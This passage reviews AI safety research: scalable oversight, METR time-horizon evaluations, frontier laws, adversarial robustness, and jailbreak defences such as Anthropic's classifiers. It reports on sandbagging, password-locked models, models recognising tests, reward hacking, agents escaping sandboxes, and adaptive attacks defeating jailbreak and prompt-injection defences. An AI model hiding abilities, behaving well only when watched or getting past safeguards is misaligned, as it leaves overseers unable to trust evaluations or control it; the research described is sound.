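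Using a single critic model is simpler than running a full debate. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, looks for mistakes in code written by other models. Such critiques help human reviewers find flaws, although critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. Another 2026 study, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, found that even a weak model's critiques could improve a stronger model in training if researchers filtered out the bad ones.

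Elasky and colleagues compared a critic with debate. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them.

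Five pairs is a small sample, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check. Still, removing the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect on the judge, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. This fits poorly with the original theory, because the PSPACE argument depends on having many rounds. Extra rounds might still be useful in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

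In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the system it supervises. They used four games, including debate and a contest to find hidden flaws in code, and rated each side with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. They also considered nested oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but oversight succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

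Different groups working on scalable oversight now share some methods, including the same reading task and consultancy baseline, but their results are not yet comparable. Elasky and colleagues did not try to fully reconcile the earlier debate studies, because the rules, tasks and judges differed too much.

### What developers use in training

Constitutional AI, the method that did reach products, is simpler than any of the 2018 proposals. Anthropic published it in 2022 and used it to train its Claude models. The developer writes a list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and learns from the rewritten versions. It then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace some of the human judgements used to train a reward model. Burns and colleagues point out that the process still started with a round of RLHF. Other developers have since adopted AI feedback.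 Elasky and colleagues report that training for tasks whose answers no program can check, such as creative writing, relies heavily on ratings from human experts, AI models or both.

Debate and amplification have no comparable record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols like these in production. Developers keep many details of training secret, so undocumented use is possible. They have shown interest in such protocols. OpenAI proposed debate, Google DeepMind ran the study by Kenton and colleagues, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a research agenda at Anthropic. The book summariser shows that a version of amplification can train a real language model, but it was a research project.

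A developer that wanted to rely on debate would have a lot left to prove. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work. To argue that debate training had made the agent safe, the company would need to show that:

- the agent had become good at debate;
- being good at debate meant being mostly honest;
- the agent would stay honest after deployment;
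- the company could tolerate the occasional mistake.

Whether AI feedback counts as scalable oversight depends on the definition. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight. AI feedback does this, since a page of principles can guide far more judgements than the people who wrote it could make. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than us at the task. The objection to counting AI feedback is much stronger under this definition, because a model that judges answers from an equally capable model may share its blind spots. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that an AI judge could have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model could learn to exploit it.

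AI feedback could still be a foundation for the more ambitious methods. Elasky and colleagues treat debate as a stronger form of AI feedback, in which a critic helps the same judge model label the same answers. A developer that already trains on AI judgements could add a critic fairly easily, which is a good reason to expect developers to adopt debate. That doesn't make today's AI feedback reliable on questions that people can't check.

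Developers already depend on AI to review AI, mainly because there is so much to review. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An expert could understand most of this code, given enough time. One OpenAI researcher wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, and that there was now really no choice but to have another copy of the model read the first copy's output. Leike and colleagues imagined AI helping people evaluate AI in a similar way, but they expected users to train each assistant to help with evaluation and to delegate details to it only once they trusted it.

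## Dangerous-capability evaluation: from first tests to legal requirements

Developers adopted capability testing much faster than debate or amplification. An outside team tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release in March 2023. By January 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish how they assess the risks from such capabilities.

### From GPT-4 to the Seoul commitments

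Beth Barnes, who had worked on OpenAI's debate trials, led a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power and copy itself to new machines without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model was ineffective at this. But the testers had only early versions and could not fine-tune them (train them further on the tasks), so a determined user might have got more out of the model. The team later became METR, a separate nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

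Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should test for a list of dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions about training and release. The first frontier safety frameworks followed within the year. Anthropic modeled its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) graded models from low to critical risk in four areas.

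The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind published a suite of dangerous-capability evaluations in March 2024. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini models on persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

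At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was only 14 months after the release of GPT-4, and there was still no agreed way to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

### How an evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. The evaluators then need a task that stands in for the harmful activity. In a typical example from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, the threat model was a person without expert training who wants to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, participants had up to two days to write a plan, which experts graded.

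The baseline group, which had access to the internet but not the model, scored 25% on average. The group that used Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

The result was just below the lower threshold, but each group's score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3, which would be harmless, to 6.3, which would be alarming, so the test did little to settle whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the danger and took the cautious course of releasing the model with stricter safeguards.

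Most capability tests run automatically, without human participants, which makes elicitation especially important. Elicitation means getting the model's best performance. A model that fails with a bad prompt might succeed with a good one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process. The evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Afterwards they look for runs that failed because of broken tasks or scored well by cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

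Evaluators increasingly share the software for this work. The UK institute released Inspect, an open-source framework, in 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer. Another team can rerun the evaluation on a new model, or replace one part and keep the rest.

METR built its own system, Vivaria, in 2023 but switched to Inspect for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Before switching, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. On a newer set of tasks, three models scored nearly the same in both systems. An established evaluator's decision to drop its own tool for a shared one is good evidence that the field's methods are maturing. The comparison also shows that an evaluator's choice of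 scaffold can change a model's score.

### METR's time horizon

The subfield's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which a METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced in March 2025. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

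The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is not a direct measure of danger. It matters for threats that require long stretches of independent technical work, such as a cyberattack or a model spreading copies of itself. METR estimates how long each task takes by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. They are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

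For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

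Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, and the curve passes through both points. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The logarithm of the odds falls linearly with ln t, so the odds are even halfway between ln 1 and ln 16, which is ln 4. The horizon is therefore four hours, and β is 1.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

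horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this is 4 × 1/4, or one hour, as expected. Real curves can be much flatter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to someone who needs reliable work from a model.

Even the 50% figure is an average over very different tasks. In METR's first version of the measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

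The table shows some later estimates. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR has since corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
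|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

By the last row, METR had too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and it warned that measurements of longer horizons were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new suite has much longer tasks and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons are doubling every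 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is presumably at least as uncertain as those in the table.

### How much the horizon depends on the tasks

The choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, and can often double or halve a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

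The fitted curve can also give odd results. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. *How to game the METR plot*, which objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks, describes an error in the other direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed at everything between two and four hours.

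The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, the number of tasks estimated to take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them.

Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models and estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time a human needs. They found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

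The estimated growth rate has proved more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate too, but this has not been tested. The growth rate also depends heavily on the period chosen. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024.

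Clean, automatically scored tasks may also be easier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, in Naam's figures, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is shaky, because Naam derived those estimates from a different index of AI ability, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. Still, METR itself has found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

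METR's November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR to use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, although the best models had improved over the past year. Progress on such tasks is harder to track because there are few of them and people have to score them.

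### When a model fails a test

Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but failing might only mean that the evaluators didn't find the right prompt or tools. Test results therefore give a lower bound on a model's ability, while developers need an upper bound to argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm.

This argument is a common part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why the method is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can analyse how its parts might fail, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities after training, and further training or new tools can add more. A safety case that was sound at release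 can therefore become outdated if somebody builds a better scaffold, even if the model hasn't changed.

Evaluators usually respond by trying harder to elicit dangerous capabilities and by leaving a safety margin. If they have fine-tuned a model on a dangerous task and it still fails badly, a user with fewer resources will probably fail too. The margin has to cover improvements in tools for as long as the model is in use, which could be many years if anyone can download its weights.

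Evaluation awareness makes failures even harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The danger is clearest in tests of how a model chooses to behave, because a model that recognises the test can simply behave well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this before Anthropic's researchers altered its activations.

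A model could score misleadingly low on a capability test by hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when told to, could score worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. This result does not show that they would do so unprompted.

Fine-tuning can partly protect evaluations against models that hide their abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the hidden ability without the password. The method relies on evaluators being able to produce good demonstrations and on the model not resisting the training. Outside evaluators often can't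 fine-tune the model, as was the case with GPT-4.

### Thresholds that moved

Developers have also changed their frameworks as models became more capable. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a tracked category and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, went further. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risks are under control.

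Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because the companies wrote their first thresholds before anybody had much experience of testing for them, and some were bound to be badly drawn. But a company that can revise a limit as its next model approaches it has an obvious conflict of interest. Test results under the early frameworks also mattered mainly because the companies had promised to stop.

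### What the law requires

Governments began to write frameworks into law while the developers were still revising them. Four laws matter most.

| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
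| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, but the duties in the Act are binding. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework, test models before release and send the results to the EU's AI Office. They must also use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

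SB 53 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

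Neither SB 53 nor the EU code sets a score that a model must stay below. The EU Act requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the subfield has few standard protocols. Inspect standardises how evaluators run a test, but not how they decide which tasks represent a real threat or what score is too high.

Outside testing has not become much more thorough either. In September 2026 METR (2026) published its pre-release evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, about as long as it needs for a single time-horizon measurement. It used five tasks and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence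 that METR had found most informative.

Companies and lawmakers therefore adopted dangerous-capability evaluations before anyone could measure those capabilities soundly. Companies published thresholds in 2023, a year and a half before the time-horizon measure existed, and SB 53 took effect when METR's suite was already running short of hard tasks. American hospitals similarly set up ethics committees quickly in the 1980s and left many of them without a clear task. The rapid adoption of AI evaluations owed more to alarm about what models might soon be able to do than to a mature method, which rapid adoption usually indicates.

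Waiting for better tests would also have had a downside. A law that prescribed the best tests of 2023 would now require tests that are far too easy, so there is a good case for requiring disclosure without prescribing methods. But a developer can meet a disclosure requirement with a poor test, as long as it describes the test honestly. The Illinois audits will make this weakness harder to ignore, because from 2028 someone outside the company will have to decide whether its safety work is good enough to pass.

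## Adversarial robustness: a decade of work on one safety problem

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers have worked on it for more than a decade, compared with only a few years for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They have defined the problem precisely, developed a standard test and published thousands of papers, but they have not solved it.

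### Tiny changes to an image

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed networks' vulnerability to the roughly linear way they add up their inputs. Even a tiny colour image contains about 3,000 numbers, and 3,000 negligible changes can add up to a large change in the output. They also trained a network on altered images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training that is still the most widely studied defence.

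In a paper for the 2018 ICLR conference, Madry and colleagues described adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and L measures how wrong the network's answer is. δ is the change to the image, and ε limits how much each colour value can change. The inner part finds the δ that makes L largest, and the outer part adjusts θ to make that largest L as low as possible on average over the training images. In the most common test ε is 8/255, so a colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 8.

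Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so researchers search for a damaging change and may miss the worst one. If the search is poor, the network learns to resist only weak attacks and looks robust until somebody runs a better search.

### Defences and refutations

Researchers usually found ways to break newly proposed defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted at ICLR that year and broke six completely and one partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Most of the others had made damaging changes to the input harder to find without eliminating them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though their designers had tried to test them against tailored attacks.

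The leaderboard RobustBench, also from 2020, was a response to this cycle. Its founders counted more than 3,000 papers on robustness and thought it was still unclear which approaches really worked. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and offers more than 80 robust models for download.

A standard attack quickly exposes many bad defences. A copy of the leaderboard on the website of Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2018 study, lists two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracy below 0.3%. But a defence can do well against the standard attack and less well against a stronger one. One from 2021 scored 71% against AutoAttack and 64% after a further test. Every robustness score is therefore an upper limit that a new attack could lower.

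### Progress on CIFAR-10

The best-known leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories such as cats and ships. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. The table gives the best result by year of publication, leaving out 2022, when no new defence beat the previous year's best. The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the others come from Carlini's copy.

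| Network | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 0% | 94.8% |
| Best of 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| Best of 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| Best of 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| Best of 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| Best of 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| Best of 2024, still top in Bunzel's 2026 data | 75.3% | 93.6% |

People get about 94% of the unaltered images right, according to an informal test in 2011 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sorted some of the images himself. Changes this small should make little difference to a person who has time to look, although *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that people in a hurry are fooled by some altered images. The best network is therefore still almost 20 points behind people, even though ordinary networks overtook people on unaltered images years ago.

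Progress has also slowed. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 9 over the next four years. At the slower pace, networks would need about eight more years to reach 94%. Much of the gain seems to have come from larger networks and more data rather than better ideas. The best network of 2023 trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

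Making a network robust also makes it less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust network gets 6.4% of them wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared 96 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points, compared with 12 points against the best ordinary network. A company would understandably not accept more errors to stop an attack that its customers may never face.

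### From images to chatbots

Language models created new kinds of attack for robustness researchers to address. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that defending language models is harder than defending image classifiers, a problem researchers had already failed to solve. This is partly because success is harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a change of limited size makes the model give the wrong label. For language models, nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and a jailbreaker can type anything. Some researchers are even trying to protect models from attackers who can retrain them.

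The problems are also harder to solve. Software finds damaging changes to images far better than people do, which makes adversarial training possible. Text is made of separate words that cannot change by tiny amounts, so the same kind of search works badly, and human experts still find the strongest jailbreaks. Developers no longer have a good way to solve the inner part of the formula, so they mostly train against attacks that somebody has already found.

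Evaluation has got worse as well. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a defence filters answers much as the judge does, it can get a nearly perfect score without being secure. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

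Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack in the average case, but they argue that security depends on the worst case, where they see barely any improvement.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed list of known attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defence they faced.

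These tests assumed a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and examined each defence alone, whereas companies usually combine several. The team also thinks that researchers now test defences less rigorously than they tested image defences a decade ago. If so, researchers have not applied the earlier lesson, even though Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on the earlier rounds of refutation as well as the 2025 tests and the paper by Rando and colleagues. The subfield depends on so few people to find its mistakes that it will probably miss some.

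### Anthropic's classifiers

The best counterexample is a set of safeguards that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two extra models that monitor a conversation. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden topics, and a language model turns the list into training examples.

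The aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in an area. Sharma and colleagues reason that one lucky answer would not help a novice much, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. About 183 people actively took part. None of their 113 reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

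However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute, with a new list that covered only chemical weapons, but tested it only with automated attacks. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge that followed in February. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026).

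| Test | Effort | Result | Cost to users and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | More than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Refused about 44% of traffic |
| Cheaper version | Automated attacks only | Blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals, 23.7% more computing |
| Public challenge | About 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak, after five days without a success | Not given |
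| Successor | About 1,700 hours | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak | Refused 0.05% of traffic |

The successor saves computing by using a linear probe, the same simple tool that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests. The probe reads the main model's activations in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier that uses more computing. The successor adds 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation did.

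The successor may also be harder to break, but this is less certain. Attackers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The organisers had also changed the questions and payments in the meantime.

Failure to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found none in an intermediate version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

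Anthropic put the classifiers into use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. When it announced the release, the company said the measures were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions, and that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks. It planned to watch for them and retrain the classifiers quickly.

Not all other companies have reached the same level. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, against attempts to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using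 only defences that some developers already have in place, so the weaker companies could improve a lot without new research.

### Progress or workaround?

The safeguard classifiers are a workaround for the problem that Szegedy and colleagues discovered. They are neural networks themselves, and nobody has shown that they lack the same weakness. Their task is also easier, because they only have to recognise a forbidden topic and can refuse when in doubt, whereas an image classifier must label every altered picture correctly.

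But a workaround can still make people safer. Attackers reported needing 27 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak in the previous generation of classifiers. Classifiers don't have to be unbreakable if they delay attackers long enough for defenders to respond, and Anthropic's plan to detect and repair jailbreaks relies on this. The classifiers are real progress if the goal is to make misuse slow and expensive.

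Rando and colleagues reasonably reply that complicated and partly secret defences are hard for outsiders to test properly. Anthropic told its attackers how the system was structured but left some details out of the paper for security. The approach also suits some threats better than others. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many good answers, while a single successful prompt injection may be enough to make an AI agent send a private file to a stranger.

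### Lessons for newer subfields

Research on robustness to small image changes looks mature by the indicators used for the other subfields. It has thousands of papers, and its shared methods are better than any in mechanistic interpretability or scalable oversight. Yet progress on the problem itself has been slow. Mechanistic interpretability got its first broad benchmarks in 2025, about five years after the work on circuits began, while robustness researchers waited seven years for RobustBench. Getting benchmarks sooner is an advantage, but RobustBench mostly showed how much of the robustness problem remained unsolved.

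The comparison is harsh on robustness in some ways, because its standard is unusually strict. An image counts as a failure if even one permitted change fools the network, and the attacker chooses that change after seeing the defence. Few other subfields use tests this strict. Leo Gao conceded that every interpretability technique scores zero on interpretability researchers' own strongest tests, and 75% is a good result by comparison.

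Defending against small changes to images was also a simplified problem from the start. Researchers chose it because it was easy to measure and because a secure system would at least have to solve it, not because they thought most real attackers would limit themselves to small changes. Some of the recent slowdown may be due to a loss of interest. None of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's data is from after 2024, and by then many researchers had moved on to chatbots.

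The comparison is fairest for work on systems that can adapt, such as models that recognise tests or learn to evade monitors. A safety method that has been tried only on models that don't resist is in much the same position as the ICLR defences before anyone had attacked them.

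## Research programmes that were replaced, stalled or closed

Researchers on adversarial robustness have worked on the same problem, with the same main defence, for over a decade. Few other AI safety programmes have lasted as long. Several well-known ones changed direction, lost their staff or closed within a few years, and their histories help show how settled the field is.

### The five problems of 2016

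In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what goes wrong. The designer may choose a bad objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to evaluate often (scalable supervision, or oversight). The system may also learn badly, which causes problems with safe exploration and distributional shift. All five problems are still open, but the methods originally proposed for them have had very different outcomes.

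| Problem | Example with a cleaning robot | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is faster | AI agents still take harmful steps nobody asked for. Penalties for changing the environment never became a standard tool. |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess | A routine problem, and evaluators check for runs that scored well by cheating. One 2016 idea, planting loopholes to see whether a system exploits them, survives in safety tests. |
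| Scalable supervision | Can't ask the owner about every object it might throw away | A subfield of its own. The 2016 idea of training a model to predict rewards became central to RLHF. |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | Practising in simulation survives, since developers train agents in isolated software environments. Agents may now be able to find a way out. |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Training on varied data survives on a huge scale, while the statistical corrections matter less. Models can still behave differently in tests and in real use. |

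Side effects are the clearest case of a method that faded. The simplest proposal was to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

R′ = R − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here R is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state of the world, s, is from the starting state, s₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues saw immediately that the robot would try to stop all change, including change caused by people. They suggested comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

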